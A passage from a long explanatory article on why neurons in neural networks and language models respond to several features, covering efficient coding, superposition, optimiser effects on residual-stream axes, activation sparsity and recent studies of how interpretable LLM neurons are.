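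Rotating a mixed code preserves all the distances between responses, so the code remains equally reliable under this kind of noise. The argument therefore shows that a network should represent combinations of features, but not whether each neuron should represent one combination or several.

### Why linear mixing can do harm

Orhan and Ma reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They found that when neurons respond to a linear mixture of several stimuli, the separate stimuli can become much harder to recover. A small example shows why. Let two neurons output weighted averages of two features, each with independent noise of variance σ²:

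r₁ = cf₁ + (1 − c)f₂ + noise
r₂ = (1 − c)f₁ + cf₂ + noise.

Solving for f₁ gives an estimate with variance

σ² × [c² + (1 − c)²]/(2c − 1)².

Without mixing (c = 1), the variance is σ². It rises to 2.5σ² at c = 0.75 and 13σ² at c = 0.6. At c = 0.5, the neurons output the same average, so the features can't be separated.

The loss arises partly because averaging weakens the signals and partly because the features' directions, (c, 1 − c) and (1 − c, c), are no longer perpendicular. For c = 0.75, restoring the signals to full strength would still leave the variance 1.56 times as large as without mixing. The rotated code from the first section also mixes features linearly, but its directions stay perpendicular, so independent noise harms it no more than it harms an unmixed code.

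The two findings are compatible because linear and nonlinear mixing change the distances between responses in opposite ways. Linear mixing averages features, which moves responses closer together without adding a dimension, while a nonlinear neuron that responds to a combination of features adds a dimension and moves responses further apart. The separate features remain easy to read from a nonlinear mixture, because adding the outputs of the "red square" and "red triangle" neurons gives "red". Recordings contain mostly nonlinear mixing, and *New insights on single-neuron selectivity* reports that purely linear mixing is marginal.

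### Which observations would tell the causes apart?

Shi and colleagues note that polysemantic responses alone don't show what causes them. A researcher should first check that the neuron really is responding to different things. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) shows that a neuron in a language model can seem to mix concepts just because the inputs share a word. For example, a neuron that responds to both river banks and savings banks may only be responding to the word "bank".

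In a small network with known features, one could then build a monosemantic code of the same width by hand and compare the losses. If the network is using superposition, the monosemantic code has to leave out features and should do worse. If the mixing is an accident of training, the monosemantic code should do about as well. More specific tests follow from the separate explanations:

| Possible cause | Observation that would favour it over superposition | Does efficient coding cover it? |
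|---|---|---|
| Two features start on the same neuron | Polysemantic neurons persist when neurons outnumber features, and their number falls roughly as 1/m | No, both codes cost the same |
| Overlapping codes are more common | Training usually finds overlapping codes, but stays with a monosemantic one if it starts there | No, it concerns the search for a code |
| Flexible readout | Mixing declines when the tasks need only the separate features | Only if the problem includes the limits of the readout |
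| Reliability | More noise leads neurons to represent more combinations | Yes, as a trade-off between energy, neurons and error |

Retraining from a different random start may not show whether the mixing is accidental. If it is, different features should share neurons each time, but the same can happen in superposition when features are equally important. Lecomte and colleagues suggest an intervention that could help. They would copy a polysemantic neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and continue training. If the sharing was accidental, each copy might take over one of the features. They proposed this as a possible cure and did not report trying it.

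Noise should also have different effects depending on why neurons mix features. If they do so for reliability, more noise should produce more neurons that respond to combinations of features. But if the cause is superposition, more noise should reduce the number of features that fit into the layer, as Bereska and colleagues found for dropout. These tests require control over training, and most also require a known list of features.

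## Which efficiency pressures act on a language model in training?

Training a language model imposes rough counterparts of most of the brain's constraints, but the standard loss does not penalize activity. Efficient coding theory therefore predicts that MLP neurons will tend towards representing single features and that the axes of the residual stream will not. It does not predict how strong the tendency will be in MLP neurons.

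### From the brain's costs to training

A language model learns by predicting the next token. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss does not depend directly on how many neurons were active or how strongly they responded.

The other pressures come from the model's design and the training recipe. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) describes an ordinary small model with 12 layers, a residual stream of 768 dimensions and 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. The recipe uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and a 16-bit number format.

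| Pressure in the brain | Counterpart in training | Where it acts | Code it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited number of cells | Fixed width | MLP layers and residual stream | Superposition, if features are rare and outnumber dimensions |
| Cost of synapses | Weight decay | Weight matrices | Neither, on its own |
| No negative firing rates | ReLU and, roughly, GELU | MLP neurons | One feature per neuron, if activity and weights both have a cost |
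| Noise | Dropout, rounding | Dropout where developers add it, rounding everywhere | Redundancy, which means mixing if neurons are scarce |
| Energy for spikes | None in the loss | Nowhere directly | – |

Weight decay only loosely resembles the energy a brain spends on synapses. In Oskin's recipe, it removes at most 0.003 per cent of each weight per step, the product of the peak learning rate (0.0003) and the decay setting (0.1). Because the reduction is proportional to the weight, small weights lose almost nothing. Weight decay corresponds to a squared penalty, which is the same for aligned and rotated codes. A brain has to maintain each working synapse, and Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints*, count this among its substantial energy demands. A brain can therefore save energy by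 having fewer connections, but weight decay puts no similar pressure on a model.

The noise in training also differs from the noise in neurons. Rounding to the 16-bit format changes a value by at most about 0.4 per cent, and the error grows with the value, so stronger activity doesn't make the signal clearer. Dropout is more like the unreliability of neurons, but Oskin's recipe doesn't list it.

Inactive neurons don't save computation on ordinary hardware either. In T5-Base, a Google language model, the second matrix of an MLP layer turns 3,072 neuron outputs into 768 numbers, which takes about 4.7 million arithmetic operations per token. If only 83 neurons are active, about 127,000 operations would be enough. But *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) notes that GPUs and TPUs are built for dense computation, so they normally carry out the multiplications by zero as well.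 Special software can skip some of them. In one test, keeping only the 128 strongest activations cut the time per token of a much larger T5 by about 10 per cent. But the loss doesn't include computing time, so this saving has no effect on the gradients.

Weight decay may still impose a weak activity cost indirectly. Transformers usually normalise the input x to an MLP layer, which keeps its length roughly constant. If the entries of x are uncorrelated and have an average square of 1, a neuron with incoming weights w has

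average of (w·x)² = ‖w‖².

Shrinking the incoming weights then shrinks the neuron's responses. This matters because Whittington and colleagues found that their networks separated features only when activity and weights were both penalised. But shrinking weights is a poor substitute for penalising activity directly, because real inputs are correlated, the formula includes negative sums that a ReLU would discard, and the normalisation layer has adjustable scales that can undo the shrinkage. A bias can also supply an offset without enlarging w, and the theorems relied on a penalty on offsets to discourage mixing.

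### Gated neurons can output negative numbers

Many recent models don't satisfy the nonnegativity assumption. Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral use SwiGLU neurons, and Gemma uses the similar GeGLU. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write the activation of such a neuron as

Swish(x_gate) × x_in,

where x_gate and x_in are two different weighted sums of the layer's input. Swish resembles a smooth ReLU. It never falls below about −0.28, but x_in can have either sign, so the product can be strongly negative.

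In one of their examples, the gate detects that "review" is a likely next word, and x_in is positive if a verb should come next and negative if not. The neuron then makes "review" more likely when x_in is positive and less likely when it is negative. The two signs have related meanings here, but they could equally well represent two unrelated features, as in the two-feature code with opposite signs.

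When two such neurons have equally open gates, their outputs are linear in x_in, so they can produce the rotated two-feature code without the offset that a pair of ReLU neurons would need. Gating still acts on each neuron separately, so the neuron axes still differ from other directions, but much of the energy argument against mixing features no longer applies.

GELU, the usual activation function in ungated models, stays closer to nonnegative, since its output never falls below about −0.17. These small negative values can still carry information. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that some neurons rely on negative pre-activations to distinguish similar inputs that differ in syntax.

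### Why the residual stream's axes should not matter

The residual stream has no such nonlinearity. Layers read from it and write to it through weight matrices. As with the word vectors described earlier, one could rotate the whole stream and adjust those matrices to match without changing the model's behaviour or the sum of its squared weights. Normalisation can introduce a slight dependence on the axes, but the simplest form of RMSNorm does not, because it divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and applies one common scale. Therefore, neither the loss nor weight decay pushes features to line up with the stream's axes.

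In large transformers, certain coordinates of the residual stream nevertheless reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied these outliers in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 of them among 1,280 coordinates. For each token, they measured the kurtosis of the coordinates, which should be about 3 if features point in random directions. It was far higher, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they measured the same activations along randomly rotated axes.

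They then ruled out the obvious causes. The outliers persisted when they used a normalisation that treats all directions alike. Rotating the trained model hardly changed its loss, so alignment with those axes wasn't necessary to limit rounding errors. They also trained a model with a fixed rotation between the stream and the layers. It performed as well as the original, but its outliers appeared along the axes in which the layers stored their weights rather than the stream's axes.

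This pointed to Adam, the optimiser that most developers use. Plain gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, whereas Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 4), SGD steps in the direction −(3, 4), while Adam's first step is in the direction −(1, 1), because each component is divided by its own size. If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam steps in the direction −(1, 0), which is the same direction as SGD. So, unlike SGD's, the direction of Adam's step depends on the choice of axes.

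Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same small model with Adam and with SGD to test whether Adam causes the outliers. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) describes a version of Adam that practically eliminated the outliers by computing its averages along rotated axes. The evidence that Adam causes the outliers is strong, but nobody has fully explained how.

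However, outliers are not evidence of efficient coding. *S2D* (2026) summarises work in which rotating the axes removed the outliers without harming performance, so they weren't necessary. A coordinate can also be very large without representing a single feature.

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) later examined what the axes represent by comparing the residual streams of 12 models. They matched each axis in one model to the axis in another that responded most similarly to the same sentences, then checked the match on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the original axes matched better in all 12 comparisons. They also matched linguistic features and human brain responses slightly better than rotated axes did. Rotations chosen to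 give the best match did much better than the original axes.

This advantage was close to zero before training and grew during it. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may again be responsible. It scales the output weights of MLP neurons separately, so an axis of the stream may receive most of its input from a few neurons and take on some of their tuning.

Oskin's results seem to conflict with this. Two models trained from different random seeds represented concepts along directions about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated directions. Oskin could also choose a random set of axes before training, and the model would adopt it without losing quality. But de Varda and colleagues paired each axis with its best match anywhere in the other model, so they could detect a weak similarity that a comparison of whole sets of directions would miss.

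Some large models are now trained with optimizers other than Adam. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), the developers of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, trained it with a variant of Muon. Muon rescales whole directions of a weight matrix instead of single weights, and *Muon-C* (2026) notes that rotating the matrix's rows or columns only rotates Muon's update. If Adam is the reason the axes of the residual stream matter, they should matter less in models trained with Muon. They may still matter a little, because developers typically keep Adam for the embeddings, which also write to the stream.

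### Sparse activity that nobody asked for

Although the loss includes no penalty on activity, trained MLP neurons are often inactive. Li and colleagues measured the share of nonzero activations in T5-Base, which has ReLU neurons. It was about 50 per cent before training, as expected with random weights, and averaged 2.7 per cent afterwards. In the first layer of a trained T5, every neuron was active on some tokens, but 93.5 per cent of them were active on fewer than a tenth of the tokens, so the low average there wasn't due to dead neurons.

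GELU and gated neurons rarely output exact zeros, so later studies measure how many activations can be removed without much loss of performance. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, set the smallest activations to zero until performance fell by 1 per cent. They could remove 50 per cent of the neuron activations in the smallest Gemma 3 model, 74 per cent in the largest and 52 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. This sparsity is much less extreme than in T5, and it reflects how many activations a model can lose, not how inactive its neurons normally are.

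A smaller share of entries could be removed from the inputs to the MLP layers, which come from the residual stream. The share was 29 per cent in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 51 per cent in the largest. Even the higher figure doesn't show that the stream's axes are sparse. Removing the smaller half of the entries from a vector of normally distributed numbers takes away only about 7 per cent of its total squared length, and such a vector looks much the same after a random rotation.

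Sparse activity doesn't require structure in the data. Li and colleagues trained image models on random labels and on images of random pixels, and in every layer fewer than 10 per cent of activations were nonzero. When they used an endless supply of random images and labels, which the network could not memorise, the share rose to between 10 and 20 per cent in some middle layers, still far below the share at the start of training.

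Their explanation concerns the start of training. Suppose the network's output is Σ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ is the activity of neuron i and the output weights vᵢ are still random, with mean zero and independent of one another and of the target y. The expected error is then

½ E‖Σ aᵢvᵢ − y‖² = ½‖y‖² + ½ Σ aᵢ² E‖vᵢ‖².

The last term is a squared activity cost, although the loss contains no explicit activity penalty. A neuron with random output weights only adds noise to the answer, so reducing its activity reduces the error. Li and colleagues proved that the gradient therefore pushes activity down for both squared error and the cross-entropy loss that language models use. Their proof covers only the last MLP layer at the first training step, because after that the output weights are no longer independent of the target.

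Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026), in *Bug or Feature²*, extended the argument to earlier layers. A neuron whose inputs come from ReLUs never receives a negative input, so the push towards lower activity makes its weights drift towards negative values. In a GPT model with 124 million parameters, 89 per cent of the sums entering the nonlinearity ended up negative, with either ReLU or GELU. ReLU turned them into zeros and GELU turned them into small values. Normalisation that subtracts the mean suppresses the drift, but the RMSNorm in most recent language models doesn't. The proof is again limited to the start of training and to ReLU, and the GPT model was the only language model they tested.

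A rival explanation applies to the whole of training. Gradient noise tends to move a network towards flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. If a ReLU neuron is well below its threshold, small changes to its incoming weights have no effect at all, so inactive neurons make a minimum flatter. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, derived an equation of the form

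fraction active = flatness measure / (squared input size × squared gradient on activations),

in which a lower flatness measure means a flatter minimum. In their experiments, the denominator grew faster than the numerator, so activity became sparser. An equation of this kind doesn't establish which quantity drives the others, and it needed measurements to show that the ratio falls. The two explanations are compatible, since the early drift could make neurons quiet and gradient noise could keep them so.

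Both explanations describe something like an efficiency pressure, but neither implies monosemantic neurons. The early penalty on activity is squared, so rotating the activations doesn't change it. Flatness favours fewer active neurons, whatever they represent. Networks become sparse even when trained on random pixels, which have no meaningful features to separate.

### The prediction for each site

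Ungated MLP neurons have nearly nonnegative outputs, and training penalises their large weights through weight decay and their activity weakly and indirectly. The energy theorems favour one feature per neuron under approximately these conditions, so ungated neurons should tend to represent one feature each. Gated neurons should have a weaker tendency to do so, and some may represent different features with positive and negative outputs. Rotating the residual stream leaves every pressure in the table unchanged, apart from rounding and any dropout applied there. Its features should therefore have no tendency to align with its axes beyond the small effect that Adam seems to produce.

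The predicted difference between the residual stream and MLP neurons is the safer claim, because it depends mainly on symmetry. How strongly MLP neurons should tend toward representing one feature each is much less certain. The theorems assume more neurons than features and exact linear recovery, whereas a language model's features are unknown and probably outnumber its neurons. Oskin's model, for example, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Counting each token as a feature gives about 65 features for every dimension of the stream and 16 for every neuron in an MLP layer, before including any grammar or facts. With so few neurons per feature, a weak pressure to save energy may not outweigh the benefit of superposition.

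Finding more monosemantic neurons in MLP layers than in the residual stream would also be weak evidence for efficient coding in particular, because the nonlinearity singles out the neuron axes whether or not training penalizes activity. The evidence would be stronger if neurons became more selective under heavier penalties on activity or weights, or if gated neurons mixed more features than ungated ones in otherwise identical models.

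## How polysemantic are the neurons of large language models?

In 2023, a project at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In October 2026, Cammarata, who had started that project, estimated that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Both the models and the methods had changed since 2023. The newer studies provide good evidence that a neuron's strong responses usually have a sensible explanation, but less evidence about weak responses and superposition.

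### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Neurons also scored low in Anthropic's 2023 study of a small one-layer model. The median neuron got 0 out of 14 for interpretability, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The leading explanation was superposition, so many researchers turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders. But *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* stresses that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, so the scores alone couldn't show that superposition was the cause.

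The best-known examples of polysemantic neurons came from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, but Cammarata now thinks that researchers misread them. The journalist 高 (2026) describes the new readings in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. According to these, the neuron that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars detects V shapes, including flames, jets of water from a fireboat and the pointed faces of foxes. Round things such as balls and wheels suppress it. Researchers had studied the neuron by generating images that activated it as strongly as possible. Because the training photographs contained so many cats and dogs, whiskers and fur appeared in these images, and the neuron looked like an animal detector.

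The other example was a car feature that the network seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata found that no later neuron uses the combination of "dog" neurons that supposedly encoded the car. Those neurons instead detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, which helps recognise both dogs and cars. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the properties of the original.

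### Retraining the old image model

Early researchers could understand almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, and reinterpreting two examples doesn't explain why. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. In the retrained model, 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

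This is the strongest evidence that a shortage of neurons didn't make the original neurons hard to read, because the number of neurons didn't change. Better tools can't fully explain the improvement either, since the original architecture still produced messy deep layers when Cammarata retrained it. Even there, the least readable neurons Cammarata could find responded to neighbouring concepts rather than unrelated ones.

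Cammarata also trained versions of the improved model over a 300-fold range of sizes, and all of them were broadly readable. In the smaller ones, a single neuron might cover many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds. 高 reports a more extreme test, in which Cammarata cut 3b, an early layer that signals cannot bypass, from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. The ten neurons were still readable but covered more. One neuron for curves and loops replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two neurons covered many kinds of circle.

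These experiments use image models and rely on a researcher to judge whether a neuron makes sense. But unlike any of the language-model studies below, they vary the number of neurons directly.

### What strong activations do in language models

Cammarata estimates that another 7 per cent or so of poles in Qwen3-32B have two related jobs, and that 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. These estimates come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their neurons on each token, looked roughly similar to ordinary ones. This doesn't support the prediction by Elhage and colleagues that such models should have less superposition, though counting jobs per pole tests it only indirectly.

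Tigges and colleagues studied a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in more detail. They first tested how much of the neurons' activity matters. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the selected experts to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent. For a model with a loss of 2, such a rise lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 6 per cent. The effect is modest, but weak activations evidently contribute to the model's predictions.

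Next, they traced which components drive each neuron and which ones use its output, and grouped these circuits into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one whose effect was far larger than the others'. A research agent then wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used the description in two tests. It distinguished passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Its simulation of the neuron's strong activations also undid 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. In a third test, new text produced from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

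The first of these tests is fairly easy to pass, because a neuron that responds to tennis would pass with the description "sport". More importantly, a description can list two unrelated things and still predict the neuron's behaviour well. The tests therefore show that neurons can be described, which is a weaker claim than that they are monosemantic. Tigges and colleagues accept this, and say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

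Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judge a neuron by what it adds to the model's computation rather than by what makes it fire. Since each neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector w to the residual stream, they ask which words that vector makes more likely. They use a technique called the J-lens, based on work by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains the measurement: nudge the residual stream at one layer, record how the final layer moves, and average over many texts. The result is a matrix J. Multiplying by the unembedding U, the matrix that turns the final layer into a score for each token, gives

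scores = U J w.

By this measure, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, fires on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

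The J-lens works through words, so it may miss concepts that the model has no token for. But it explains why neurons can look more polysemantic than they are. A neuron that makes one useful change in many situations will respond to many different kinds of input.

Other work suggests that neurons are practical units of study. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits built from MLP neurons are as sparse as those built from sparse-autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text without training. This method generally did better than keyword and similarity searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

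### What counts as one job?

A neuron can be polysemantic by one measure and monosemantic by another, as the "John" neuron is. The main approaches differ as follows:

| What researchers measure | A neuron does well if | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | a short text predicts when it fires | the text may list unrelated things |
| Modes | one group of circuits accounts for most of its effect | the count depends on how finely one divides the groups |
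| Output concepts | it adds one concept at a time | unrelated inputs, and concepts without a word |
| Separability | its activations differ clearly between concepts | it may respond to all of those concepts |

The separability score of Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compares a neuron's activation distributions for different concepts by their Jensen–Shannon distance. With base-2 logarithms, this distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Suppose a neuron outputs about 1 for cats, 2 for tax law and 3 for French. The distance between the distributions for any two of these concepts is then close to 1, even though the neuron responds to three unrelated things.

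*Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most strongly associated with one concept consistently respond to others, but that each concept tends to produce its own range of activation strengths, with little overlap. If so, looking only at a neuron's strongest activations will make it seem less polysemantic than it is, because this misses the concepts in the lower ranges.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 per cent figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. Weak activations mostly seem to be responses to related things. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats, and one for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some apparently unrelated responses of the *Titanic* neuron came before the word "boat", which the neuron was predicting. The analysis tool missed this because it covered only the preceding text. In small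 samples that Cammarata examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97 per cent of cases were not arbitrary mixtures.

Counting poles instead of neurons can also overstate monosemanticity. If a gated neuron's positive outputs mean one thing and its negative outputs something unrelated, each pole is clean but the neuron still represents two unrelated features. The smallest example of superposition stores two features in one dimension this way. If 90 per cent of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent in this respect, 81 per cent of neurons have one main job at each end. Those two jobs may be opposite ends of one property, as with V shapes and round ones, or they may be unrelated, so the share of strictly monosemantic neurons could be well below 90 per cent.

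Cammarata's explanation of the remaining mixtures, "recursive generalization", raises a similar difficulty. A neuron starts with one concept and grows offshoots, which grow offshoots of their own. One neuron began with the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, but the last phrase doesn't even contain "iy", and with enough steps an ingenious observer could connect almost any two concepts. The explanation is more convincing when researchers watch the offshoots appear during training, as Cammarata did, and would be more convincing still if they could predict the next one.

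### Larger models and stranger texts

Tigges and colleagues' sparsity figure comes from one model, but *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same kind of test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the study measured how many neurons had to stay active on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 per cent. In all four families of dense models, the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That number rose much less in other families, sixfold in Qwen3 and 1.4-fold in Granite.

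More active neurons make a model's computation harder to read token by token, but they aren't evidence that each neuron is more polysemantic, because a larger model may detect more features of the same text. The budget of 2.9 per cent of the loss is also smaller in absolute terms for larger models, because their loss is lower. A low count wouldn't show that neurons were monosemantic either, since how often a neuron fires doesn't determine how many features it responds to.

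Two of inneratom-ai's other findings bear more directly on the claim that neurons are clean. The first concerns the model's "shared expert", a block of neurons that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With that block included, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons under their rule, compared with 7.8 per cent when counting only the selected experts. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share to 12 per cent. The second finding is that, in two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens sent to them by the router, which decides which experts process a token. Grouping the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the selectivity came from sorting the tokens beforehand. It isn't clear that this applies to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the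 choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

The choice of text may also matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) suggests testing the neuron descriptions on gibberish, malicious prompts, system prompts, glitch tokens that make models behave oddly, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. This is a good objection if the aim is safety, because safety depends on anticipating how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations. A neuron could have a rare second function that doesn't show up in ordinary text but still matters in an attack.

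### Superposition between neurons rather than in them

Readable neurons don't rule out superposition elsewhere in a model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that features share dimensions in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. The claim applies to well-trained networks near full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

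Part of the argument is that the residual stream needs compression more than the neurons do. In Oskin's small model, the MLP layers together have 48 neurons for every dimension of the stream. Even if each neuron represented exactly one feature, the vectors the neurons write to the stream would have to overlap.

Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. If 100 features of strength 1 are active along random directions in the 768-dimensional residual stream, reading one of them picks up interference with a variance of roughly 100/768, or a standard deviation of 0.36. A neuron with a suitable threshold can discard much of this interference. If the neurons were also in superposition, they would write further interference back to the stream. A network could correct such errors, as in Adler and Shavit's construction, but Linsefors doubts that this is worthwhile.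 Their construction uses several neurons for each result, which is a lot if neurons are scarce.

Finally, Linsefors cites evidence from VPD, a method that decomposes a model's weights into simpler components. VPD found fewer active components than neurons in the MLP layers. If that count is right, those layers did not need superposition. But the count would also be low if VPD had merged several small components into one.

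Work from Anthropic supports the half of the argument about the residual stream. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies the effective connections between features that communicate through the stream. Because the stream is narrow, unrelated features can have large connections. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections joined features that were never active together in millions of tokens, as one would expect from accidental overlap. But Turner and colleagues reject the other half of the argument. They take neurons to be polysemantic, with each activation contributing to several features depending on context. They assume this without testing it, whereas Shone and Dunlap's sampling is direct evidence against it, at least for strong unrelated concepts.

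Language models can know more facts than they have neurons because they store facts in their weights, which far outnumber their neurons. This answers an obvious objection to Linsefors, that models know too many facts for their number of neurons. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build an MLP layer that stores F facts with a number of weights proportional to F log F, the lowest possible rate. Picking one of F possible answers takes log₂ F bits, and the layer has to do so for F facts. An MLP layer in Oskin's model has about 4.7 million weights in its two matrices. If each held one bit, the layer could store about 260,000 facts, or 85 for every neuron.

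Some of those 85 facts may involve the same concept. For example, a neuron for France and a neuron for capital cities could both make "Paris" more likely, and each could help with many other facts. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that these neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact.

### Coarse concepts or unrelated mixtures?

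When a layer has too few neurons for every feature, it can merge related features into coarser ones, or it can overlap unrelated features, which works if they rarely occur together. The toy models are known for overlapping features, while Cammarata's shrunken image models seem to merge them, which raises the question of whether the image models refute the theory.

It conflicts with the usual assumption that features are independent, but not with the toy models' mathematics. Suppose two features are each present with probability p, and both together with probability q, and they have to share one dimension. Storing them with opposite signs, as in the first section's example, gives an expected squared error of 2q. The network could instead store their sum, f₁ + f₂, and estimate each feature as half of it. That gives the right answer when both or neither are present and an error of 1/2 when only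 one is, for an expected error of p − q. Merging is therefore better if

p − q < 2q, or q/p > 1/3.

The network should merge two features if more than a third of the inputs that contain one also contain the other. Wheels and windscreens might meet this condition. Different kinds of car probably don't, since a car is usually only one kind. This calculation would favour giving them opposite signs.

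InceptionV1's ReLU neurons can't output negative numbers, so a single neuron can't use that option. A more general reason to merge kinds of car is that some mistakes matter less than others. Suppose there are four kinds of car and four kinds of dog, all equally likely, and one is present at a time. A neuron that is either on or off could respond to all four cars, or to two of the cars and two of the dogs. Either way it carries one bit. Suppose also that the penalty is 0.1 for confusing two cars or two dogs, and 1 for confusing a car with a dog. If a later layer guesses the exact kind from this neuron, its average penalty will be 0.075 when the neuron responds to all four cars and 0.525 when it responds to the mixture.

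The efficiency accounts in earlier sections therefore predict different things:

| Account | What it assumes | Code it predicts when the budget is tight |
|---|---|---|
| Toy models with independent features | rare features, all errors measured separately | unrelated features overlap |
| Toy models with correlated features | the same, but some features often occur together | those features merge |
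| Counting bits | every distinction is worth the same | no preference |
| Minimising expected loss | some confusions cost less than others | coarse concepts |
| Energy theorems | enough neurons and exact recovery | neither, since nothing is lost |

Cammarata's results best fit Park and Pillow's formulation of efficient coding, which minimises expected loss. They also resemble those from the food-restricted mice, whose neurons responded to a wider range of neighbouring orientations rather than to unrelated things. However, the mice were short of energy, whereas the image models were short of neurons. Ganguli and Simoncelli's result that common stimuli should get more neurons with narrower tuning suggests that a small network should mostly merge rarer concepts. InceptionV1 partly fits this, since its training data contained far more dogs than cars and 高 notes that it has more neurons for dogs.

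The language-model results are harder to count in the theory's favour. The energy theorems rely on nonnegative outputs, but the one-layer model that scored very low in 2023 had ReLU neurons, while Qwen3 and Llama have gated neurons, whose outputs can be negative. If anything, this is the opposite of what the theory predicts. It isn't a fair test, though, because the models differ in many other ways and the methods have improved a lot.

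Coarse neurons and superposition can also coexist. Suppose one of three features is present at a time and two neurons represent them like this:

A = (1, 0), B = (1, 1), C = (0, 1).

A later layer can recover A, B and C as ReLU(h₁ − h₂), ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) and ReLU(h₂ − h₁), so the two neurons represent three features. The first neuron responds to both A and B. It looks like a readable detector for a broad range of angles if the features are curves at neighbouring angles, but polysemantic if they are a cat, a car and a legal phrase. When A and C occur together, the later layer reads B instead. This is a reasonable compromise between two angles, but it makes no sense to read a cat and a legal phrase as a car. A network that minimises its loss should therefore tend to overlap neighbouring features.

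The layer that Cammarata cut to ten neurons would be a good place to look for such a code. If a decoder could recover a curve's exact angle by comparing the ten outputs, the layer would be superposing related features. If the decoder could recover only the presence of a curve, the network would have discarded the angle.

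## Does limiting activity in training make neurons monosemantic?

Strict limits on activity can make neurons much easier to interpret, at least in a small model. In the clearest experiment, a language model could use only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer at a time. Short descriptions predicted the activity of these neurons far better than that of neurons in an ordinary model, but the model needed eight times as many neurons to perform as well as the ordinary one. The effects of milder limits are less certain, and many studies of sparse activity measure only speed and performance.

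### Making neurons compete

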